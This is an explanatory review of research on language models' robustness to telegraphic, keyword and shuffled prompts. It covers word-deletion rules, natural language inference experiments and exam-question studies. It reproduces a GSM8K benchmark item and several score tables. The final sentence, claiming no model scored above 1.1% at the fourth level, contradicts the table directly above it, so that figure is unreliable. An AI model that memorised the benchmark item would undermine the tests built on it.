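# Robustness of language models to telegraphic and ungrammatical prompts

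## What a telegraphic prompt removes and what a model must recover

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. An instruction-following model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has been trained further to carry out a request, called a prompt, instead of merely continuing it. People often write prompts in fragments, without articles, prepositions or punctuation ("recipe leftover rice quick"), and some do so on purpose. A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and providers charge by the token. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) sums up the advice as "Talk short. Drop grammar. Save token". People who write this way want something ordinary done and aren't trying to trick the model.

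Human readers routinely understand text with missing words. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so people wrote "arriving Tuesday noon meet station". Headlines leave out "is" and "are", and people rarely type full sentences into search engines. Readers can fill in what is missing because language is redundant, so much of a text can be predicted from the rest. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured this redundancy by asking a reader to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and supplying the right letter after every miss. The reader guessed 89 of 129 letters (69%) and missed mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. From such experiments, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English is roughly 75% redundant, counting patterns that span up to 100 letters.

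Shannon's shortened text keeps the letters that a reader guessed wrong and replaces each correctly guessed letter with a dash, so a second reader who guessed exactly as the first one did could rebuild the whole passage. A fragmentary prompt is not guaranteed to be recoverable in this way, because someone who strips out the prepositions leaves no marks where they were and has not checked that each one could be guessed.

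### Which words go

A function word, such as an article, preposition, conjunction or auxiliary verb, mainly marks grammatical relations. A content word is a noun, main verb, adjective, adverb or number, and names things, actions or properties. English has about 150 function words, but they make up around half of ordinary text, so people who want to save tokens are inclined to drop them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, relate the distinction to vocabulary growth, noting that speakers keep coining nouns and verbs ("iPhone", "to fax") but hardly ever coin prepositions.

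Experimenters usually use software to delete words. A tagger tags each word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner (the class of "the" and "this"), and a rule then deletes every word with certain tags. Jurafsky and Martin put taggers' accuracy on English at 97%, about the human level, even though a common word like "back" can take six different tags. If errors were independent, a twelve-word sentence would contain at least one wrong tag nearly a third of the time, so even a strict rule sometimes deletes a word it should keep.

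A telegraphic prompt omits most function words, and often punctuation, but keeps the word order. A keyword prompt keeps at most the nouns, verbs and numbers. Experimenters compare these degraded versions with the clean prompt, which is the full, grammatical version. Adeyemi and colleagues define the levels exactly. Their telegraphic rule deletes determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles (the "up" of "give up"), the "to" of an infinitive, and modal verbs such as "can" and "should". Their keyword rule keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and a stricter rule drops the verbs too.

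A telegraphic prompt leaves out words from a sentence that somebody meant and keeps the rest in their original order. A misspelt prompt, by contrast, still contains every word, but the model may split the misspelt words into unusual tokens. Shuffling also keeps every word but destroys the order, so a "not" survives but nobody can tell what it negates. For this reason, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses deletion and shuffling as separate treatments. Machine-generated nonsense does not start from a meaningful sentence. A search program assembles a string of tokens that steers a model towards some output, though no person would see a request in it.

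### One sentence under several rules

A user might send a model one letter with the prompt "Summarise the letter for my father but do not mention the price". Removing the articles loses nothing, because there is only one letter to summarise. Removing "for" makes the father's role ambiguous, since he could be the summary's reader, the letter's writer or its subject. Removing "not" reverses the instruction about the price.

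Whether a shortened prompt keeps "not" depends on how the word is tagged, and its part of speech is a borderline case. One widely used tag set treats it as a particle, and so as a function word, while the Penn Treebank set, which Adeyemi and colleagues use, treats it as an adverb. Their telegraphic rule keeps adverbs but their keyword rule removes them, so the negation is lost at the keyword level.

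Many people use a cruder tool, the stopword list, which is a fixed list of frequent words that programmers delete before they search or count text. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 such lists for English, ranging from 24 words to 988. Of the 2,066 distinct words in these lists, only 64 appear in more than 80% of them. Most of the lists include "not", but the negation in "don't" is often kept because several common programs split the word into "do" and "n't", and among the packages they examined, only CoreNLP's list includes "n't". Such a program, used with most of these lists, would remove the negation from "do not mention the price" but keep it in "don't mention the price".

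Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, avoids the trap by hand. That system takes a standard stopword list and removes the negations and question words from it before use, because deleting "not" or "why" would change what the writer is asking for. Its harshest tag rule, nicknamed "caveman", also makes an exception for them. Applied to the letter prompt, the rules give these results:

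| Deletion rule | Remaining text | What a careful reader can still tell |
|---|---|---|
| Articles only | Summarise letter for my father but do not mention price | Everything |
| Telegraphic rule of Adeyemi and colleagues | Summarise letter my father do not mention price | The task and the ban on the price, but not the father's role |
| "Caveman" rule of Chokshi | Summarise letter father do not mention price | The same, and not whose father |
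| Typical stopword list | Summarise letter father mention price | The task, with the ban reversed |
| Keyword rule of Adeyemi and colleagues | Summarise letter father do mention price | The task, with the ban reversed and made emphatic |
| Nouns only | letter father price | The topic, but no task |

Two of these rules are called caveman style, but they produce opposite instructions about the price. A finding that models "tolerate caveman prompts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which words the rule deleted.

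### Lost information and unfamiliar form

A model can get the letter prompt wrong after a deletion for two reasons. One is information loss, where the deleted words carried meaning that nobody can infer from the rest. The other is unfamiliar form, where the meaning can still be inferred but the text looks unlike the text the model learned from. If a model fails on "Summarise letter for my father but do not mention price", the cause must be unfamiliar form, because the meaning is all there. If it mentions the price after reading "do mention price", the cause is information loss. The model has followed the prompt correctly, and a better model would make the same mistake.

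If a model fails because the form of a prompt is unfamiliar, more training on fragments could fix the problem, and so could a program that restores the missing words before the model reads the prompt. Neither helps when the prompt has lost information. The model then needs context, such as an earlier message in which the father asks what the letter is about, or it has to ask the writer.

Which words fall on which side? Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2024), in *TRIM*, give the example "I went to the marathon in the city center", which shrinks to "went marathon city center". A reader easily restores "to", "the" and "in". The missing "I" could have been any personal pronoun. To sort function words in general, they hid one word at a time in 100,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and had a language model guess it. For each word they computed

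$$\Delta P = P(\text{actual word}) - P(\text{best alternative}),$$

where both probabilities are the model's, given the surrounding text. A high average means that the context leaves little doubt about the word.

*TRIM* then took the 25 function words that proved most guessable, from a list of 127, and trained small models to restore them to text that lacked them. The text consisted of large models' answers, which *TRIM* shortens to save money, rather than prompts. One model, with 0.2 billion parameters, restored about 82% of the missing words, and about 90% of the words it inserted were correct. So removing the most guessable function words loses little information. But the test was easy, because the words were chosen for being guessable and the models worked on whole paragraphs, which offer far more context than the father's one-line prompt does for recovering its missing "for".

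The same experiment gives a rough measure of how unusual stripped text is for a language model, using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The perplexity of GPT-2, an older model, rose from about 26 on the full answers to about 159 on the stripped ones, and fell to about 32 after the small model had restored the words. Part of the rise occurs because perplexity is an average per token and the deletion removes the tokens that are easiest to predict. But even if the missing fifth of the tokens had been perfectly predictable, removing them would raise perplexity only to about 56. The rest of the rise comes from the broken form and the loss of function words that help predict what follows them.

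Stronger evidence that form matters separately comes from varying the training instead of the prompt. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compares models trained on natural English with models trained on altered versions in which function words behave differently. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones after all function words had been removed, and performance fell most for those trained on natural English. Since the same words were removed for every model, the difference must come from what each had learned to rely on. Judging grammar is an unusually harsh test of this kind of deletion, because function words are much of what there is to judge. A model asked for a summary may have plenty of other cues.

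### Knowing the task and doing it

Task recovery means working out which task the writer meant, and task success means carrying it out correctly. A model can manage either without the other. Given "Summarise letter my father", a model might recover the task but have little success, writing a clumsy summary for the father. It might instead miss the task and write him a graceful new letter.

A test score can misrepresent how well a model understands a shortened prompt. Adeyemi and colleagues include an arithmetic question in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. They shortened the question from 64 tokens to 30 with LLMLingua-2, a program that has learned to score tokens and drop the least informative, and it dropped the word "four". A model that understands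 the task and calculates correctly then gets (16 − 3) × 2 = 26 and is marked wrong. A score can also be too high, because a model that has recovered nothing still gets 25% of four-option questions right on average by guessing.

As a partial remedy, Adeyemi and colleagues also check whether each response agrees in meaning with the one the same model gave to the clean prompt. A wrong answer that agrees with the earlier response suggests that the model could not answer the question even with the clean prompt, while one that disagrees is more likely to be due to the deletion. Agreement is an imprecise measure for this purpose, because two correct answers can differ considerably in what else they contain.

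### Where in the prompt the words go missing

A prompt usually contains an instruction, often some supporting text such as a letter to be summarized or a few worked examples, and, in exam-style tests, a set of answer options. Dropping "not" from the instruction reverses the task, while dropping one from the letter may spoil one sentence of the summary, or have no effect if the letter makes the same point twice.

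Experiments with LLMLingua-2 suggest how large such differences can be. Its developers used it to shorten the worked examples that precede a question, and reported about 79% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Adeyemi and colleagues used it to cut about half the tokens from the question itself, and their three models scored between 20% and 35%. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different models and LLMLingua-2 was not built for short questions. It makes sense that shortening the question does more harm, because a question states each number once, while a worked example mostly repeats a pattern.

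Accuracy can fall even more abruptly when answer options lose their labels. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LLMLingua-2 treated labels such as "A:" and "B:" as uninformative and deleted them. All three models fell to 6–7% accuracy, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They could presumably still identify the right option but could not give its letter. The tag rules of Adeyemi and colleagues keep the labels, so they do not cause this failure.

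The wording of the options matters too, at least when they are alike. Chokshi compared GPT-4o-mini's responses to full and stripped prompts by cosine similarity, where a score of 1 means practically the same meaning. Open questions averaged 0.92, close to the 0.97 of a control that tidied only spacing and punctuation. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short scene, averaged 0.67. Chokshi argues that content words are enough to convey an open question, while choosing between similar continuations depends on small words that specify the exact situation. That seems plausible, but the stripping removed words from the scene as well as the continuations, and the score measures whether answers changed, not whether they were wrong.

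### Three questions for the experiments

The main question is whether instruction-following models recover the intended task from telegraphic and keyword prompts. The letter example suggests that the answer will differ between the two and depend heavily on whether the rule for dropping words keeps ones like "not".

Success with telegraphic prompts cannot settle the more theoretical question of whether language systems need well-formed syntax at all. Word order is part of English syntax, and deleting words leaves the order of the remaining words intact. "Dog bites man" has no function words, but its word order still shows who bit whom. Answering the question requires experiments that change the word order or use sentences whose structure conflicts with their meaning.

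A fall in accuracy can overstate how much understanding a model has lost. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that damaged input pushes models towards giving nearly every item the same answer, which lowers accuracy even where the model could still tell the items apart. They correct for that preference where they can, and report retention, the share of above-chance performance that remains after the damage.

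## Sentence pairs with whole word classes removed

Researchers first studied stripped text with a test called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors", rules out "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints this example from the instructions given to the writers of one dataset. The test suits deletion experiments because every pair has a known answer and a small word can change it.

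MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Paid online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For ANLI, writers produced hypotheses intended to fool a strong model, in three rounds, and the premises are much longer than MNLI's. Random guessing scores about 33% on both datasets.

### Encoders and scrambled text

The first models in these experiments were encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing a reply. Researchers fine-tune an encoder by training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task, so it doesn't have to infer the task from its input.

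In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI pair in 100 different ways, so that no word kept its place. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one shuffle. A model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so the share of shuffles labelled correctly is more informative. For pairs RoBERTa had labelled correctly in normal order, that share was 71%. Two human experts correctly labelled 58% and 38% of a sample of 200 shuffled pairs, but the sample contained only shuffles that RoBERTa had got right, which biases the comparison in the model's favour.

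Other tasks gave similar results. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence per item in six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. On five of the tasks, 75% to 90% of the models' correct answers stayed the same. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) altered MNLI hypotheses. When they sorted the words alphabetically, 79% of RoBERTa's answers stayed the same, and when they deleted the half of the tokens that mattered least to the model, 69% did. Crowd workers called 86% of the texts produced by that kind of deletion incomprehensible.

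Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleted whole word classes from MNLI sentence pairs. BERT scored 83.7% on the intact pairs, 79.3% without determiners and 69.8% without nouns. With only nouns and verbs left, it scored 52.9%. Some of the nounless pairs that BERT got right look impossible to judge, such as "In the other, the beat the" followed by "The are a better" (labelled neutral). Others still make some sense. For example, "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" seem to contradict each other, because "not all" and "every" remain. A high score on stripped text can therefore include some real inference.

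Results also depend heavily on the task. A follow-up study, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022), removed nouns from eight GLUE tasks. RoBERTa's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%, since a review without nouns may still contain adjectives such as "awful". On the grammaticality task, its score fell from 64 to 18 on a scale where 0 is chance.

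### How much of the loss is unfamiliar form?

Removing words can hurt a model by taking away information and by making the text unfamiliar. Training on stripped text should mainly reduce the second effect, so it allows a rough estimate of each. When Talman and colleagues trained BERT this way in 2021, its drop from deleting determiners shrank from 4.4 points to 2.4, and its drop from keeping only nouns and verbs shrank from 30.8 to 22.4. Unfamiliar form could therefore account for nearly half of the smaller drop but only about a quarter of the larger one. Even these shares may be too high, because the training could also teach the model which remaining words tend to go with which label.

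For word order, unfamiliar form seems to matter more. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) shuffled the words of each sentence, then used a program to reorder them without access to the original order. The program repeatedly cut the sentence into pieces, rearranged them, and kept a new order whenever the language model GPT-2 assigned it a higher probability. BERT scored 83.7% on intact MNLI pairs, 65.5% on shuffled ones and 79.4% on reordered ones, so reordering recovered about three quarters of the loss.

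### Answers that the hypothesis gives away

A model can sometimes label a sentence pair correctly without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, and it labelled 53.9% of MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses often added a negation such as "no" or "never" when asked for a contradiction, and a reason or purpose when asked for a neutral sentence. Researchers call patterns that give away the label annotation artefacts or shortcuts.

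Shortcuts are one explanation for the encoders' scores on stripped text. If "never" in the hypothesis is enough to suggest a contradiction, deleting every noun does little harm. A second explanation, for newer models, is that their web training data may include the benchmark itself, so a model might recognise a damaged pair and output the label it memorised.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate these explanations by testing eight large language models. Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3 have downloadable weights, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 run on a provider's servers. The models got no training on the task. Each prompt contained the two sentences, the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" and the permitted answers. The deletions affected only the two sentences and left the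 instruction intact. The results therefore concern how well models understand stripped material, and can't show whether a model would work out the task from a stripped instruction.

### Retention and centred accuracy

A fall from 90% to 60% means something different on a yes-or-no test than on a test with three answers, because guessing earns 50% on the first. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore measure retention:

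$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact text, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on damaged text and $c$ the score expected from guessing. Retention is 100% if the model's score does not drop and 0% if it falls to chance. RoBERTa, fine-tuned for comparison, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns, so its retention is (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

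Retention also depends on how strongly the damage pushes a model towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its favourite answer to 52% of intact MNLI pairs but to 87% of those without nouns. Such a model may still find contradiction more likely for real contradictions than for other pairs, without its ever coming out on top. Centred accuracy corrects for this. For each kind of damage, it subtracts from every answer's score the average score of that answer over all $N$ pairs, and then picks the highest:

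$$\hat{a}_i = \arg\max_a \left( s_{i,a} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{j,a} \right)$$

where $s_{i,a}$ is the model's score for answer $a$ on pair $i$. The correction doesn't use the right labels. By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained only 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns. By centred accuracy, it retained 49%.

The 49% describes how well the model can still tell the pairs apart, but someone who types a stripped prompt gets the uncorrected answer, so the 22% is closer to what they would experience. Centring would also treat answering "neutral" every time as a bias, though that might be a reasonable response from a reader who can't make out the pairs.

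### Which deletions hurt

With nouns removed, the systems that answer directly retained 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. RoBERTa retained the most on MNLI and Mistral Large 3 the least, but Mistral's result is uncorrected and probably too low because its provider returns no answer scores. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 retained 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

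The table shows retention for the six models for which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could compute centred accuracy. The rows marked with an asterisk cover only the four models with downloadable weights.

| Damage to both sentences | Retention on MNLI (%) | Retention on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners removed | 91–93 | 91–95 |
| Pronouns removed | 94–99 | 92–99 |
| Conjunctions removed* | 98–99 | 94–100 |
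| Numbers removed* | 96–98 | 65–71 |
| Adverbs removed* | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| Verbs removed | 64–79 | 49–64 |
| Nouns removed | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept* | 68–77 | 24–42 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 30–38 | 8–25 |
| Words shuffled | 32–52 | 2–26 |

Removing any one class of small words lowers scores only slightly, even on ANLI, but removing them all together lowers scores more. On MNLI, the separate losses from removing determiners, pronouns, conjunctions and numbers add up to 14 to 21 points per model, while keeping only the four content classes lowers scores by 23 to 32 points. The rest of the loss must come from removing prepositions and particles, which nobody tested separately, or from removing several classes at once.

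Training on stripped text had improved encoders, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried something similar with the two OLMo models by putting five solved examples in the prompt. When the MNLI test pairs had lost their nouns, removing the nouns from the examples as well made no difference, and OLMo 3 32B retained 72% either way. A few stripped examples are evidently not enough to get a model used to such text, at least when the nouns are missing.

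With nouns removed, Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons before answering, retained nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). The other language models retained at least 1.9 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI, except Mistral Large 3, which retained about 1.6 times as much. Grok also did better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI. Reasoning might help a model reconstruct missing words or make it less reliant on shortcuts, but the evidence comes from one model, tested on 400 items per task and scored by raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open whether other reasoning models would do the same, which is a serious gap because many people now use such models.

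### Had the models memorised the test?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation would be a natural explanation for why models still perform well on it when word classes are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for memorisation in several ways.

They first hid a content word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model often succeeded, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered 29% of the words in MNLI and 27–34% in the three rounds of ANLI. If it had memorised MNLI in particular, it should have recovered noticeably more words there than in ANLI.

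OLMo's training text is public, which allows a more direct check. A search of an earlier version of that text for strings of 13 consecutive words from the benchmarks found 21% of MNLI's premises but over 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds. The ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so the models had probably read the source articles rather than the test itself. Long hypotheses from either dataset hardly ever appeared. Performance is more fragile on ANLI than on MNLI, even though familiarity with the premises should have made it sturdier.

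Familiarity did not help within a dataset either, as pairs with a premise in the training text lost about as much accuracy as other pairs. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven showed a reliable difference, and these pointed in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four. *Lost in Inference* (2024) similarly reports next to no effect of contamination on several inference benchmarks, including MNLI and ANLI, for other models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

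These checks are incomplete. The search covered OLMo 2's training text because no index of OLMo 3's existed yet. It would also miss a reworded copy of the benchmark. The training data of the hosted models is unknown.

The evidence for shortcuts is stronger, but on MNLI the explanation fits some models well and others badly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a classifier on hypotheses alone and called an MNLI pair easy if the classifier got it right. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 10.2 points less when the words were in random order. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same tendency. But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when the nouns were removed, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference.

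### Pairs that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses in two styles. For 168 items, they gave the models MNLI's instructions and examples. For 148 others, they told the models to avoid the best-known cues to the label, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair a sentence from the earliest version of a new Wikipedia article with one from its latest version. Fourteen volunteers then judged the pairs without knowing the intended label, and the final set contains only items on which they agreed with it.

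The robustness seen on MNLI persisted on new items, whereas it should have vanished if memory explained it. Without nouns, the eight models retained 50–75% on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. Every model did better on the MNLI-style items, but the gap ranged from 25 points for Qwen3.8-27B to 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a gap of 4 could easily be chance with so few items. Within the MNLI-style set, models lost 11 to 28 points less on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the rest. This was also true of the hosted models, which makes their different behaviour on MNLI itself harder to explain.

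The "cue-free" items may still contain some cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that classifiers reading only hypotheses written by language models reached 86–96% accuracy, so model-written hypotheses also contain cues. The classifier that checked the new items had learned only the cues in MNLI's human-written hypotheses. It scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, but it could have missed cues peculiar to the two models that wrote them. Most items also had just one human judge, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

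### Only nouns and verbs

The most interesting condition for people who shorten prompts keeps only nouns and verbs. It is slightly harsher than the keyword rule of Adeyemi and colleagues because it also deletes numbers. The order of the two styles reverses in this condition. The seven models tested on it retained 42–59% on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the cue-free ones. Every model retained more on the cue-free items, by 12 to 26 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

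Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to the shortcuts that each deletion leaves in the sentences. Deleting nouns leaves "not", "no" and "never", which a model can still treat as signs of a contradiction. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes these words. In the new items, 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word and none of the cue-free ones do, so only the MNLI-style contradictions can lose this cue.

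Results for adverbs on the older datasets support the explanation, because taggers usually count "not" and "never" as adverbs. Adding adverbs to inputs that contained only nouns and verbs raised the retention of the four open-weight models by 19 to 24 points on MNLI, but by only 1 to 5 points on ANLI. Adverbs are also the only single class in the table whose removal clearly hurts performance on MNLI more than on ANLI.

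But a negation also changes what the sentence means. Sinha and colleagues quote an MNLI pair with the premise "He and his associates weren't operating at the level of metaphor" and the hypothesis "He and his associates were operating at the level of the metaphor". The right label is contradiction. With only nouns and verbs left, both sentences become "associates were operating level metaphor". A model that answers "entailment" is right about the text it was given but is marked wrong. Some of the drop in performance on MNLI-style items must come from lost information of this kind, and the experiment can't separate it from the drop caused by losing a shortcut. The difference hardly matters to a user, since a rule that keeps negations, such as Chokshi's "caveman" rule, avoids both problems.

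Length may contribute too. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so more content words probably survive in them.

The cue-free result is encouraging for keyword prompts, although the items are easy. Qwen3.8-27B's retention of 71% means it still labelled about 79% of them correctly from nouns and verbs, against 97% with the full text. On ANLI, which is difficult even with the full text, the same deletion left six models with 8–25% of their above-chance performance. Nouns and verbs seem to be enough when the inference is simple and does not involve negation, but far from enough when the answer depends on details.

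A telegraphic prompt would normally keep adjectives and adverbs as well. In a test that kept them, four models retained 68–77% on MNLI and 24–42% on ANLI. The ANLI figures are probably too low for real telegraphic prompts, which keep their numbers. The test removed numbers, and removing them alone lowered retention on ANLI to about 70%.

### When the model already knows the answer

Keywords seem at first to be almost as good as full text on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 1,519 of its yes-or-no questions and stripped words from the evidence passages but not from the questions. They scored the answers by AUC because the models tend to say yes when the evidence gets worse. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random one whose answer is no, so guessing gives 0.5. With only nouns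 and verbs left in the passages, five models retained 83–96% of their above-chance AUC.

They also retained 64–89% with no passages at all, most likely because they already knew the biomedical facts. The contribution of the stripped passages should therefore be measured from that baseline. OLMo 3 7B retained 64% without passages and 83% with stripped ones, so the stripped passages supplied 19 of the 36 points that full passages add, or 53%. By this measure, the stripped passages kept 51–73% of their value for four of the models, which is a respectable share for text without function words but far below 96%. The estimate for GPT-4o is 23%, but it is very uncertain because the model did nearly as well with no passages as with full ones.

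### Why a surviving score does not make syntax unnecessary

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) gives some support to the idea that language systems can do without syntax. Encoders trained on sentences in scrambled order still did well after fine-tuning, and the paper attributes most of the success of such models to statistics about which words occur together.

If shortcuts and real inference can earn the same benchmark score, the score doesn't show that models understand the sentences or that they understand nothing. All eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested scored 93–98% on intact items without the familiar cues, so the models can draw inferences when those cues are missing, but they may not need to on MNLI.

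A model may also cope with damaged syntax because it has learned syntax well. Whitammer and colleagues' program could restore a sensible word order only because GPT-2 had learned which orders are likely in English. They conclude that order adds little information to the words of a typical sentence, and that models can infer it from what they have learned. This works for typical sentences, but given the words of "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat", a program that picks the most likely order might well have the cat chase the mouse. When three human raters compared rearranged Wikipedia sentences with the originals, the share judged similar in meaning dropped sharply for sentences longer than 20 words.

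Tests differ in how often they contain sentences of this kind. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) tested encoders trained on scrambled text on harder tasks that depend more on context. These encoders had trailed normal ones by about 3 points on average on GLUE, and they trailed by about 8 on the harder tasks. One of those tasks asks who "he" is in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. The gap was among the largest on two datasets whose makers had filtered out items that a model could solve from superficial cues.

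## Exam questions reduced to keywords

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed words from the sentences that a model had to compare but left the question about them intact. People who shorten their own prompts shorten the question as well. Adeyemi and colleagues tested this in their CAVEWOMAN study, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. They shortened 11,465 exam questions to four different degrees and gave every version to eight models. Four of the models run on a provider's servers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other four are small and have downloadable weights: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

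The questions come from five datasets. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems with numerical answers, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, each with a short supporting passage. The other three are multiple-choice. ARC-Easy covers school science, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and MMLU-STEM covers harder science and mathematics. The prompts are short, with averages ranging from 33 tokens in CommonsenseQA to 117 in BoolQ.

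### Janet's ducks at each level

Each filter level deletes everything the previous one deleted and more. The table shows how the published rules apply to each piece of the question about Janet's ducks.

| Clean | Telegraphic | Keyword | Nouns and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs day. | Janet ducks 16 eggs day | Janet ducks 16 eggs day |
| She eats three for breakfast every morning | She eats three breakfast morning | eats three breakfast morning | three breakfast morning |
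| and bakes muffins for her friends every day with four. | bakes muffins her friends day four. | bakes muffins friends day four | muffins friends day four |
| She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily | She sells remainder farmers' market daily | sells remainder farmers market | remainder farmers market |
| for $2 per fresh duck egg. | $2 fresh duck egg. | 2 duck egg | 2 duck egg |
| How much in dollars does she make | How much dollars does she make | dollars does make | dollars |
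| every day at the farmers' market? | day farmers' market? | day farmers market | day farmers market |

A fourth level keeps only the first 15 nouns and numbers. In this example, the text stops at "remainder farmers market", just before the price, so nobody could work out the answer, $18.

The telegraphic version is easy to follow, except that without "with", the muffin clause ends in "day four", which looks like a date. A tagger labels "how" as a question adverb and "much" as an adjective or adverb, and the telegraphic rule deletes neither, so "How much" remains. The keyword rule deletes both, along with the question mark and the dollar sign, so the question disappears at this level. A reader who has seen enough school arithmetic could still guess that the answer to a story about eggs ending in "dollars" is a sum of money. Chokshi's "caveman" rule would have kept "How" and put the question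 mark back.

The keyword rule lists five of the six Penn Treebank verb tags, omitting the one for present-tense verbs with subjects such as "ducks" or "they". Read literally, the rule deletes "lay" but keeps "eats". The example on Adeyemi and colleagues' project page keeps "lay", so the program may differ from the published list.

Janet's problem loses little when shortened, because most of its meaning is in the numbers and the word "remainder". Other problems would lose something essential at the telegraphic level. "The price rose by $5" and "the price rose to $5" both become "price rose $5". "Three boxes of 12 pens each" becomes "three boxes 12 pens", which could mean 12 or 36 pens in total. The tag for determiners covers "no" as well as "the", so "no change" becomes "change". The keyword level also removes comparisons, so "Ann has five more apples than Tom" becomes "Ann has five apples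 Tom".

### Scores on arithmetic and on yes-or-no questions

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model got right.

| Model | Clean | Telegraphic | Keyword | Nouns and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.1 | 42.2 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 41.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
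| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 25.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 6.8 |

At the fourth level no model scored above 1.1%.

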